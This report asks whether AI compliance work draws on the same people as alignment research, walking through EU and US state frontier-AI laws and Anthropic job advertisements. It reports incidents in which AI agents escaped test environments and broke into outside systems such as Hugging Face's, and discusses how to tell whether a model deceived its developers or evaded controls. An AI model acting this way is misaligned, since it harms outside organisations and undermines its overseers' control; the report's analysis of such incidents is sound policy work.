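# Do AI compliance staff and alignment researchers come from the same talent pool?

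## The laws, the two kinds of staff and the dispute

AI compliance is the work a company does to meet its legal duties as an AI developer. AI alignment is research into making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. The two have come into contact because governments have begun to regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The European Union and California already require these companies to assess their models for severe risks, document the results and report to a regulator. New York and Illinois will follow from January 2027.

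A developer that follows the EU's Code of Practice must send the regulator a Model Report before releasing a new model in Europe. The report sets out the model's risks, the tests the company ran and the safeguards it put in place. If a lawyer who would otherwise be reviewing contracts writes it, the company pays a salary and alignment research goes on as before. But a researcher might write it instead of working out how to catch a model that deceives its overseers, and alignment research would then lose weeks of work that the company's accounts don't show. Several people probably write the report together, so the loss depends on how much of the work researchers do.

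### The people and the terms

An alignment researcher develops or studies methods for making AI systems pursue their developers' aims. One might train a model to lie, then check which detection methods catch it. The main job of compliance staff is to make sure the company meets its legal duties, and they usually have a background in law, policy, audit or programme management. One might keep the calendar of reporting deadlines and get the figures from engineers. Many people at an AI company fit neither description, such as a security engineer who builds hacking tests for models, and these people matter a good deal to the dispute.

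A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, evaluators set up a computer with a known security flaw and record whether the model breaks in. The model may fail only because the evaluators gave it poor tools or instructions, so a serious evaluation includes elicitation, the technical work of bringing out the model's full abilities.

Safety frameworks and safety cases both rely on the tests. A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it assesses and manages severe risks; Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one. California's statute uses the name "frontier AI framework" and defines it as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", as quoted in Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence,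 that one system is safe enough for one stated use. A developer might argue that a model can safely answer the public's chemistry questions because it failed every weapons-related test, and because the elicitation was good enough for those failures to be evidence that it lacks the ability.

The unit of labour is the full-time equivalent (FTE), the work of one person employed full time. Two researchers who each spend a quarter of their year on compliance add up to half an FTE.

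### Which laws apply, and to whom

The four laws that matter here have a good deal in common. CSIS, a Washington think tank, compared nine state bills, international codes and industry proposals on frontier AI in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found four obligations in all of them: a written safety framework, its publication (often with redactions), a risk assessment, and measures to reduce the risk.

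The EU AI Act has the widest reach. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, explains that the Act's safety duties apply to every company that has used at least 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the Commission's AI Office grants a waiver. The Code of Practice is voluntary and sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among the signatories of its safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it must show by other means that it complies, and the Commission warns in its guidelines that such companies may get more requests for information.

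The three state laws are very similar. All of them have a computing-power threshold ten times the EU's, and all reserve their heavier duties for "large" developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. California's SB 53 came first, followed by New York's RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 became law in early July 2026. It is the first state law to mandate independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

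The state rows in the table below come from a comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The EU fine comes from Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

| Law | Developers it covers | Dates | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, safety duties | At least 10²⁵ operations in training; model deployed in the EU | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
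| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | In force since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds; some link to New York | From 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds; some link to Illinois | Registration from 1 January 2027; safety framework and annual audit from 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

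The American half of this table is unsettled. The United States has no federal statute on frontier models, and according to CSIS, an executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws. Michigan and Massachusetts are discussing similar bills. In Europe, the AI Office's power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models began on schedule. The "delay" in the news concerns the duties for high-risk AI systems, which an amending package, the AI Omnibus, moved to December 2027 and August 2028, as Help Net Security reported in *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

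### Enforcement so far

The EU began enforcement four months ago and has so far only asked questions. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues the AI Office's "first tool of choice". If these dialogues fail, the office can demand information or access to a model, order safeguards, impose fines, or have a model withdrawn from the market.

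The AI Office went beyond dialogue in October 2026. Over the summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their testing environments and hacked outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relays reporting from Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests dealt with issues such as security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. On security, the Office wants to know whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

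On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. As of 6 December it had opened neither. A spokesperson said only that it was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, since it exempts research and both happened during testing.

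However the cases turn out, the requests are a good example of compliance work. A lawyer can draft the reply and argue about the research exemption, but only someone who understands the test environment can say whether a model could escape from it.

### Why substitutability matters

Substitutability is how readily one kind of worker can replace another in a task without loss of quality. Where it is high, a company with a new legal duty can hire another lawyer or programme manager, which large frontier developers can afford. Where it is low, such as for a test that a programme manager can't run, the company has to move a researcher off other work or hire one from another employer. New researchers take years to train, so less research gets done in the meantime. When the lost research is alignment research, the loss is called crowding out.

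The words "without loss of quality" matter in that definition because a company can always tell a lawyer to write the chapter on evaluations. The chapter may be poor, and the regulator may not notice. A shortage of qualified people can therefore lead to lost research or to bad reports, and a company with a deadline might well settle for bad reports. Anyone who looks only at where researchers spend their time would then wrongly conclude that compliance staff had coped.

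A law takes no extra time from a researcher who would have run the same tests without it. This is probably common. CSIS says the state proposals that became law were the modest ones that mirror what the industry already does, and Gluck says developers may put the required disclosures in system cards, the long technical documents that many of them already publish with new models. So some of the hours a company records as compliance are hours its researchers would have spent on the same tests anyway.

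### The two positions, and one in between

The case for separate pools starts from the fact that the statutes mostly require companies to produce documents. Gluck notes that neither California nor New York explicitly mandates any specific test. California's form for reporting a safety incident has spaces for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A competent programme manager can fill that in after one conversation with an engineer. Registering with a state office and running an anonymous complaints channel are routine for a compliance department. Latham & Watkins told clients that a programme built for California and New York should need "only modest adjustments" to fit the overlapping parts of the Illinois law. When a document does need technical content, researchers have usually produced it already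 in their own work, and compliance staff only have to collect it and get the wording right. If alignment researchers still end up filling in forms, that is a management failure the company can fix by hiring.

However, a risk report is only as good as the tests and judgement behind it. Someone has to choose the tests, notice when a model did badly only because a test was poorly designed, and argue from the results to a conclusion about safety. According to Kodama and Chen, the Code says evaluators should, where appropriate, have access to the model's internal activations and to versions with minimal safeguards, enough computing power and engineers, and time before release, with twenty business days or more recommended. These resources are of little use to someone who cannot interpret activations. The lack of prescribed tests in the state laws can also be read as a reason to need expertise.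 A junior employee could work through a fixed checklist, but an open-ended duty to assess catastrophic risk requires someone who knows what to look for. And because California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, someone has to judge correctly whether a model has crossed one of the framework's danger thresholds.

Regulators seem to have drawn a similar conclusion about their own staffing. Of the AI Office's 140 staff, 40 work on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*), and a panel of 60 independent experts supports the office (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The 40 may well include lawyers, so the figure is weak evidence about research skill. A company that sends only lawyers to a technical compliance dialogue will be able to discuss little of the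 technical material.

Both arguments are good, largely because they are about different tasks. They support an intermediate position, that compliance staff can do some of the work alone, researchers must do some of it, and the rest needs both. The audit clause in the Illinois law reflects this division. Auditors need not be safety researchers, but their "demonstrated competence" must include experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier-model safety. The text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* before final passage also required audits to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which few researchers are likely to have had reason to learn.

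Latham & Watkins expect such auditors to be hard to find. They warn that financial auditors and compliance consultants may lack the AI safety expertise, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the law demands. This is weak evidence, because it is a law firm's forecast about audits that aren't required before 2028. But it suggests that each group may be unable to do the other's work, and that moving researchers into compliance may produce bad compliance as well as less research.

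The intermediate position is easy to agree with, but it isn't very informative until someone estimates the research-level share, the fraction of compliance work that only a person with research skill in AI evaluation or safety can do well. If that share is a twentieth, the people who see separate pools are right for practical purposes, but if it is half, they are badly wrong.

### Three meanings of "the same pool"

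Part of the disagreement is about what "the same pool" means. It can mean that the same individuals do both jobs. For example, a company might ask an alignment researcher to spend three weeks responding to the AI Office because she knows the model best, which delays her own project. The research time is lost immediately, and in principle someone could measure it from her calendar.

The phrase can also mean that both jobs call for the same training, which does not imply that alignment research loses anyone. For example, a developer might staff its evaluations with physicists and security engineers who have the skills for alignment research but would never have gone into it. Their CVs would look just like those of the alignment team, but hiring them would not shrink alignment research. Someone surveying job advertisements could easily mistake this overlap in skills for crowding out.

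Sharing a talent pool can also mean that both jobs attract the same recruits. A mathematics graduate who worries about AI risk might become an alignment researcher, or might take a policy job at a frontier developer that requires no research skill. If she takes the policy job, alignment loses a potential researcher to work that a lawyer could have done. Calendars and CVs wouldn't show this loss, because no working researcher changed jobs and the two jobs share hardly any skills. The loss is slow and can occur even if substitutability is perfect. Developers also face competition for these recruits, since the AI Office needs its own safety staff and Illinois's auditors will need access to some by 2028.

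## What the laws require, task by task

Only some compliance tasks need a researcher. A large developer must give New York a list of its owners, which a paralegal can prepare in an afternoon. If the developer's model breaks into another company's computers, the developer may also have to explain to the EU's AI Office why the model did so. A good alignment researcher might spend months on that question and still not be sure of the answer.

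Most of the hard tasks come from the EU. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out the safety and security duties in ten commitments, which divide into 32 measures. The measures vary widely in how much work they take, from testing the model for every serious risk to keeping incident records for five years, so counting the ones that need a researcher would be misleading.

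### Three kinds of work

Sorting the duties by the skill they need is more useful. Administration is work that can be done with a calendar, an organisation chart and a list of contacts. Translation means turning technical facts that others have established into a document for a regulator or the public. The translator has to understand those facts and know what to ask engineers. A task needs research-level judgement when nobody knows the relevant facts yet and someone has to design a test or construct an argument to find them out.

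The table sorts the main duties this way. The state duties follow Gluck and Kodama and Chen.

| Kind of work | EU Code of Practice | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Administration | Name who is responsible for each part of risk management; send frameworks and reports to the AI Office on time; keep incident records for 5 years and model documentation for 10; tell staff about whistleblower protections | Publish a contact channel, release date and supported languages for each model; run an anonymous complaints channel (California); file a statement of owners and contacts (New York) |
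| Translation | Write up the framework; describe the model and its uses; fill in most of an incident report; publish summaries where necessary | Write up the framework; summarise risk assessments for the public, and those on internal use for the state; report incidents |
| Research-level judgement | Design and run evaluations; estimate the probability and severity of harm; justify a risk as acceptable; find the root cause of an incident | Carry out the assessments that the company's own framework promises; decide whether a model has deceived its developer |

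Some duties belong in more than one row. Writing a framework looks mostly like translation, since most of it is a high-level description of what the company does. But the developer must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. A tier is a level of danger that the company defines in advance, such as a model being able to give a novice real help with a known pathogen. A policy analyst can collect other people's forecasts, which the Code permits, but may struggle to tell which to believe.

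A policy writer can also misstate a technical finding without noticing. Suppose a model fails every test of weapons knowledge and the writer summarises this as "the model cannot help anyone build a weapon". An evaluator would have made the weaker claim that the tests found no such ability. The difference could matter in court. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though it excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. So someone with technical knowledge should read the summary before it goes out, which might take an hour.

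Security fits none of the rows. The Code requires developers to encrypt their model weights (the numbers that training produces) and check the backgrounds of people with access to them, among many other things. This takes skill, but it is mostly ordinary work for security engineers, few of whom would otherwise be doing alignment research.

Even hiring a researcher may not be enough for the work in the bottom row. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of companies' published frameworks, warns that defining tolerable levels of risk, and measuring and reducing risk, "may require methods that do not yet exist".

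The AI Office has already asked model providers about all of this. It sent formal requests for information to some of them on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It sent more in October, to OpenAI and Anthropic, about their escaped agents. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, thinks the August requests mean the office expects companies to have appointed a representative and drafted their documentation by now. A company can prepare for much of that without a researcher. In August, the office also asked providers of models with "systemic risk", the EU's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models, about their safety duties.

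### One release through the EU calendar

Suppose a developer has just signed the Code and plans to release its most capable model yet in the EU on Monday 1 March 2027. These are the developer's main deadlines under the chapter by Samwald and colleagues.

| Latest date | What the developer must do | Main kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February 2027 | Approve its framework, then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days | Translation |
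| 1 March 2027 | Finish the full risk assessment and give the AI Office the Model Report | Research-level judgement and translation |
| 22 March 2027 | Submit the complete Model Report, if the AI Office has accepted a delay | Translation |
| 1 September 2027 | Update the Model Report, unless an exception applies | Research-level judgement and translation |
| 1 March 2028 | Check whether the framework is still adequate and whether the company has kept to it | All three |

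The first date could come sooner, because the developer must also approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model.

Most of the researchers' work falls before 1 March. The Code recommends at least twenty business days for testing, which would take up every working day in February. Someone then has to interpret the results, decide whether the risk is acceptable and write the report, so testing would have to begin in January. If the tests show an unacceptable risk, the developer has to add safeguards or restrict the release, and then assess the model again.

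Much of the report is easier to produce than its length suggests. For example, it must include the model's system prompt (the standing instructions the model gets before a user types anything) and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An engineer can export these with a script. A programme manager can collect the outside evaluators' reports and the list of security measures.

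A developer may submit the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith, but it must send an interim report without delay. The interim report must include the justification for treating the risks as acceptable and any developments that change the wider risk picture, such as a model's written reasoning becoming harder for humans to follow. The developer can therefore postpone the description of the model and the write-up of its tests, but not the argument for releasing it. This mostly helps compliance staff, who get up to three more weeks, while researchers get almost no extra time.

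The six-monthly update applies only to models that are among the developer's most capable on the market. The developer must base the update on a full risk assessment, although it can reuse the parts that are still appropriate. It can skip the update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed since the last report, if a more capable model will replace it among the developer's most capable within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one for every risk the developer has identified.

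That last exception is valuable because it also removes the need for outside evaluators and a public summary. To use it, the developer must show that the new model opens up no materially different route to harm, that it scores no higher than the older model on suitable benchmarks apart from trivial differences, and that nothing else known about it would materially raise the risk. The benchmark comparison needs only a spreadsheet, but a researcher has to judge whether a change in training has opened a new route to harm. A few days of her work may save the company weeks of testing. The exception will mostly help with cheaper or smaller models, because a new flagship usually scores higher than the last one.

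Some report updates have no fixed date. If a developer gives a released model new tools and this seriously weakens the case for its safety, the developer must complete a new assessment and an updated report before the change reaches the market. Compliance staff can plan for the September deadline, but they depend on engineers to tell them about a change like this, and on someone with research skill to recognize that it affects the safety case.

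Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers that still sell these models could face one-time extra work that summer.

### A serious-incident report, point by point

One of the escapes of summer 2026 affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in-house when the models got out of the test environment and broke into some of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI told the public and the AI Office, according to Bastians and Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026). The case is a good example of what a full report under Measure 9.2 would involve.

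The company first has to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report. This is largely a question for lawyers, and the law doesn't settle it. Bastians and Herbosch argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems". Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which broke the story, notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be.

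If the company does have to report, it has two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably fall under the five-day limit, which runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

The initial report covers points 1 to 7 of the measure. Point 1, the start and end dates, comes from server logs. Point 2 is the harm and the victim, here the Hugging Face systems that the models got into. Point 3, the chain of events, is the hardest, because someone has to reconstruct how the models got from the test environment to another company's servers. But security engineers do this after any break-in, and a compliance officer can write it up. Point 4 identifies the model, and point 5 describes the material that shows its involvement, such as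 transcripts of what it did. For points 6 and 7, the company states what it is doing about the incident and what it recommends the authorities do. Managers make those decisions, probably with a lawyer checking the wording.

Point 8 requires a root-cause analysis, in which the company describes the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed. A security engineer can find a badly configured network, which might explain how a model got out but not why it used the opening. The model might have taken the outside servers for part of the exercise, or it might have recognised that they were real and carried on because its training had rewarded finishing the task. Each case would need a different fix. To tell them apart, someone would have to read the model's reasoning, rerun the situation with details changed and perhaps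 examine its internal activations. This work is very close to alignment research, and an alignment team might well want to do it even if no law required it.

Point 9 covers patterns in the company's monitoring data that could be connected to the incident, such as earlier near misses. An analyst can search the logs for other attempts to reach outside servers. But if the underlying problem is that the model ignores signs that its surroundings are real, the relevant near misses may not involve servers, so the analyst needs the answer to point 8 to know what to search for.

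The deadlines let compliance staff and security engineers handle the first week while researchers work on the cause. Until the incident is resolved, the company updates its report at least every four weeks, adding further information as it becomes available. The final report, with all nine points, is due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident. The company has some say in how long the researchers spend, because it has to report only to the best of its knowledge, and Samwald and colleagues tie the level of detail to the severity of the incident. A company short of researchers could therefore file a thin root-cause analysis.

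American incident reports are shorter, but the decision to file one can be harder. California allows 15 days. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, according to Gluck. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A break-in that injured nobody and did less than a billion dollars of damage would probably count as a critical safety incident only if the model had used deception to get round its developer's controls. The definition in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of the statute, also requires that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk and occurred outside a test designed to provoke it. So a programme manager can fill in the four-item form, but someone able to read the model's transcripts must first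 decide whether the model used deception.

### How promises set the skill in California and New York

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. The company chooses the approach, and California does not demand state-of-the-art evaluations, as the EU does, or give guidance on evaluators' qualifications, as the Code does. A developer could apparently meet the duty to publish by describing an approach that consisted of running a few public benchmarks.

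However, the developer must then do what it has published, which is why Kodama and Chen describe a framework's commitments as legally binding. Two companies with equally capable models could make commitments that require different staff. One might promise to run trials before each release to measure how much the model helps novices with laboratory work on pathogens. It would then need experts in biology and experimental design for every release, and California could fine it for skipping a trial. The other might promise to "consider relevant evidence" about biological risk, which an engineer and a policy analyst could probably do. Both would be obeying the same law, so we can't tell from the statute alone what share of the work is research-level.

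This gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that finds its commitments too demanding can weaken them, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The publicity may deter some companies, but the Code is probably a stronger check on its signatories, because lowering a promise in California doesn't lower the standard of testing they must meet in Europe. The EU does let developers decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable, but they must define it in advance so that they can't adjust it just before a release, as CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains.

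Companies' promises already differed widely before SB 53 took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Anthropic's framework 49% and OpenAI's 35% on governance, which covers matters such as who is responsible for risk, compared with 25% for Microsoft and 21% for Amazon. This is a little surprising, since Microsoft and Amazon have large, long-established governance departments, which should help most with this part of a framework. One explanation in the study is that governing frontier AI takes practices that ordinary corporate governance lacks, which would count against relying on conventional compliance staff. The study also suggests that these companies may not have bothered to apply what they know, or that they face less outside pressure because their models are less capable. The scores don't show which explanation is right. They also measure what companies wrote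 down, which may differ from what they do.

SB 53's other documents mostly require administrative work and summarizing technical work. For each new model, a developer publishes a transparency report that gives the developer's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers add summaries of their risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and anything else they did to follow their framework. They also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A policy writer can produce these summaries in a few days if the assessments exist. But properly assessing whether a company's own models could escape its oversight takes the same skills as alignment research.

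New York's law adds few technical requirements. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, which compares the final version with SB 53, describes the required frameworks and transparency reports as identical, although in January Kodama and Chen expected the RAISE Act to require more detailed frameworks than California does. The main addition is a disclosure statement, set out in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. A privately held developer must list everyone with a stake of at least 5%, along with earlier holders from the preceding five years. It must also give its addresses and three points of contact, and renew the statement every two years. Preparing the statement doesn't require a researcher, though failing to file it costs $1,000 a day.

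This could change. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the act lets a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services write rules. If the office specified how developers must test their models, New York could, without a new statute, require far more research skill than California does.

### The executive who monitors risk

Measure 8.1 of the Code also requires a developer to divide up responsibility for managing systemic risk. Samwald and colleagues describe one arrangement that the AI Office will presume to be good enough. In that arrangement, a board committee oversees the whole process. Executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates, and delegate parts of that responsibility to their managers. Someone like a head of internal audit assures the board that the process is adequate. Another executive, such as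 a chief risk officer, supports and monitors risk management, which includes conducting the risk assessments. This person must not also be responsible for core business activities that may produce the risk, such as research and product development.

The EU rule restricts what the executive is in charge of but doesn't require any particular training, so the post doesn't have to go to a compliance professional. A former head of research could take the job after giving up the research department, and so could a bank's risk manager who has never trained a model. The rule is presumably meant to prevent someone whose success depends on releasing a model from also judging whether it is safe to release.

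The rule also doesn't remove the need for research skill among the executive's staff. The people who run the evaluations need technical expertise wherever they work in the company. Measure 8.2 also requires the company to give those responsible for risk suitable resources, including computing power, which a department that only reviewed documents would hardly need. A risk manager hired from a bank for this post would need a team of evaluators or have to borrow them from the research department, and her independence would be less useful if she couldn't check their conclusions herself.

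Measure 8.1 involves researchers more directly, because the executives who own the risks can include a head of research, an example the Code itself gives. Owning a risk includes managing the response to serious incidents. In a month with such an incident, that could take a good deal of a research leader's time, and no chief risk officer could take over the whole job.

The wording leaves room for dispute. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study from the Commission's digital policy department, focuses on Measure 8.1 as the part of the commitment most in need of clarification. It is unclear, for example, whether a safety chief can both direct alignment research and monitor risk. Alignment research is research, but it is hard to call it an activity that produces systemic risk. On a strict reading, the company would have to split the post to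 be sure of meeting the measure, either by hiring a second senior person or by taking its safety chief off alignment.

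## Whom AI companies hire to run compliance

The EU's rules allow a developer to put either a former head of research or a bank's risk manager in charge of monitoring risk. Job advertisements are good evidence of which kind of person a company wants. The most direct example is Anthropic's advertisement for an *AI Compliance Officer*, a senior post in Dublin. The officer will build and run the company's compliance programme for the EU AI Act and similar laws elsewhere, and needs no experience of AI research.

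### The compliance officer in Dublin

A job site listed Anthropic's advertisement *AI Compliance Officer* (2026) on 12 August, ten days after the EU began enforcing its rules for general-purpose models. The officer joins the company's Integrity & Compliance department and reports to its head. According to another Anthropic advertisement, *Sanctions Compliance Lead*, one group in that department handles AI regulation together with economic sanctions and export controls.

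Most of the job is turning legal duties into controls, which are routine checks that the company does what the law requires. For example, a company might not allow a model to be released in Europe until a named person has confirmed that the AI Office has the Model Report. The officer tests these controls on a schedule by checking whether staff followed the procedure, while someone else tests the model. She also keeps a log of contacts with regulators, trains staff, prepares for inspections and reports to the board.

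Anthropic requires candidates to have built or run a compliance programme in a regulated industry, such as financial services, medical devices or telecoms. It also wants someone who has dealt directly with regulators and presented to a board, and prefers at least eight years in regulatory compliance. It prefers but does not require familiarity with how AI systems are developed and evaluated, "even from a non-technical background". So someone who had run compliance at a medical device company could get this job without having read any alignment research.

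That background prepares the officer less well for one of her duties, which is to be an accountable reviewer of the documents that go to regulators. If a Model Report states that the elicitation was good enough, she shares responsibility for a claim she may be unable to check. She can still ask who checked it and insist on seeing the record. Anthropic also expects her to work closely with teams that know more, including the Responsible Scaling team, which oversees the company's commitments under its safety framework.

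### Lawyers, coordinators and researchers

Anthropic's lawyers work more on the documents themselves. Its *Regulatory Counsel, AI Regulation, US* is responsible for the published safety frameworks, model documentation and incident reporting that American laws require. Candidates need a law degree and a licence to practise, while familiarity with model evaluation is again only preferred. The Dublin equivalent, *Regulatory Counsel, Content & Frontier AI Regulation*, works mainly on rules for online content, but also deals with the AI Office and would help answer information requests like the ones the Office sent in October.

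Other posts are for coordinators. Anthropic's *Program Manager, Responsible Scaling Policy* tracks which duties each model triggers under the company's safety framework and gets risk reports through testing, review and publication on time. Anthropic wants at least eight years' experience running compliance or governance programmes in which a missed step had real consequences. The manager must also be able to read a technical evaluation report and summarise it in a short memo for decision-makers. Anthropic's *Research Operations, External Artifacts* role involves similar work on system cards, with more writing and editing.

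The research posts have quite different requirements. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* is for people who run experiments, such as training a language model to subvert the company's own safety techniques and measuring how well it succeeds. Candidates should have significant engineering experience, some experience of empirical AI research and some familiarity with safety research. They do all their interviews in the programming language Python and need no formal certificates. Evaluation posts are similar. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Model Evaluations* requires strong Python, and its *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (RSP Evaluations)* is a post on a team of engineers who build automated tests of whether models are safe to release.

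| Anthropic post | Place | Main background Anthropic asks for | Annual salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Compliance Officer | Dublin | Running a compliance programme | €200,000–255,000 |
| Regulatory Counsel, content and frontier AI | Dublin | Law licence; online content regulation | €280,000–350,000 |
| Program Manager, Responsible Scaling Policy | San Francisco or New York | Compliance or governance programmes | $190,000–235,000 |
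| Research Operations | Remote, US | Project management and technical writing | $260,000–310,000 |
| Regulatory Counsel, US | San Francisco or New York | Law licence; technology regulation | $335,000–385,000 |
| Alignment Science researcher | San Francisco | Engineering and some AI research | $350,000–500,000 |

Hardly anyone could qualify for both the American lawyer's job and the alignment researcher's, because that would take a law licence and experience with machine-learning experiments. The talent pools for the lawyers and the Dublin officer barely overlap with the one for alignment researchers.

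The pay also suggests that the programme manager comes from a different talent pool from the researcher. The middle of the researcher's pay range is $425,000, twice the middle of the programme manager's. A programme manager who could do alignment research would have a strong reason to switch, and a company that needed a researcher in the programme manager's post would have to offer much more.

The advertised pay ranges for lawyers and researchers overlap between $350,000 and $385,000, so pay doesn't separate the two groups. Good regulatory lawyers are scarce too, and may be getting scarcer. An earlier Anthropic advertisement, for *Regulatory Counsel*, offered $265,000 to $320,000. The middle of the range has since risen by about 23%, although the newer post may be more senior. These figures leave out company shares, which could be worth a great deal at Anthropic. The research advertisement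 refers applicants to the system card for Claude 4, a 2025 model, so researchers may earn more by now.

### Who supplies the content

This evidence shows who coordinates compliance, but the person who coordinates a document may write very little of it. Anthropic's wording shows that "ownership" can be misleading. The American lawyer is to own compliance documents "end to end", the programme manager is to manage risk reports "from end-to-end", and a later version of Anthropic's *Research Operations, External Artifacts* says a third person is to drive the production of risk reports "end to end". Up to three people therefore have overall charge of much the same material, and none of them runs an evaluation.

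Anthropic says its system card coordinator chases drafts from "dozens of researchers" in alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), safeguards and other teams. This is partly compliance work, because system cards can contain the disclosures California requires. The coordinator keeps the schedule and makes the text consistent, while the researchers provide the results and usually the first draft.

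The alignment post is even better evidence against separate pools. Anthropic lists "alignment assessments" among the team's research topics. These include examining a model before release, writing safety cases about the risk that it is misaligned, and working with outside evaluators. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must do much the same things, so Anthropic hires alignment researchers to do some of the research-level work that the Code requires. It was doing so by the time of Claude 4, before the EU could enforce anything, so the law may have added little to their workload. But anyone who looked only at the compliance department's advertisements would miss these researchers.

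The advertisement refers to "dozens of researchers" but gives no figure for the time each one spends, so the diversion of effort could be small. If thirty researchers each spend two days on a system card, the total is sixty working days, or roughly a quarter of one person's year. If each spends two weeks, the total is 300 working days, which is more than a year's work for one person.

The Responsible Scaling team, on which the Dublin officer will depend, has advertised for both specialists and a generalist. In an older advertisement, Anthropic said it was not hiring generalists for the team and wanted two safety case specialists, one for tests of what models can do and the other for safeguards. By January 2026 it was seeking a "pragmatic generalist" in *Program Manager, Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). I doubt this means Anthropic decided it didn't need specialists, since these are different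 posts, and a team that already has specialists is more likely to need someone to organise their work.

Coordinators can still reduce the load on researchers, and by more than their job titles suggest. Anthropic expects the person who handles risk reports to find gaps in technical arguments and push back when a safety argument is flawed. A good science writer can do some of this. She will notice if a draft states that the safeguards block requests for help with pathogens but the results table shows that one in ten got through. She probably won't notice if poor elicitation made the model look less capable than it is. Her work saves researchers from rewriting and arguing over terminology, but someone with research skill still has to check that the tests were good.

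Department names are also a poor guide to skill. According to Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)*, the Frontier Red Team is a technical research team within the company's Policy organisation. A count of Anthropic's policy staff would therefore include research engineers who study highly autonomous models, making it an unreliable measure of how much compliance work non-researchers could do.

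### The Frontier Compliance Framework

Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published the framework the law requires, called the Frontier Compliance Framework. It covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control over them, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It sets out tiers of model capability for these risks and the company's approach to safeguards, and describes how Anthropic protects its model weights and responds to safety incidents.

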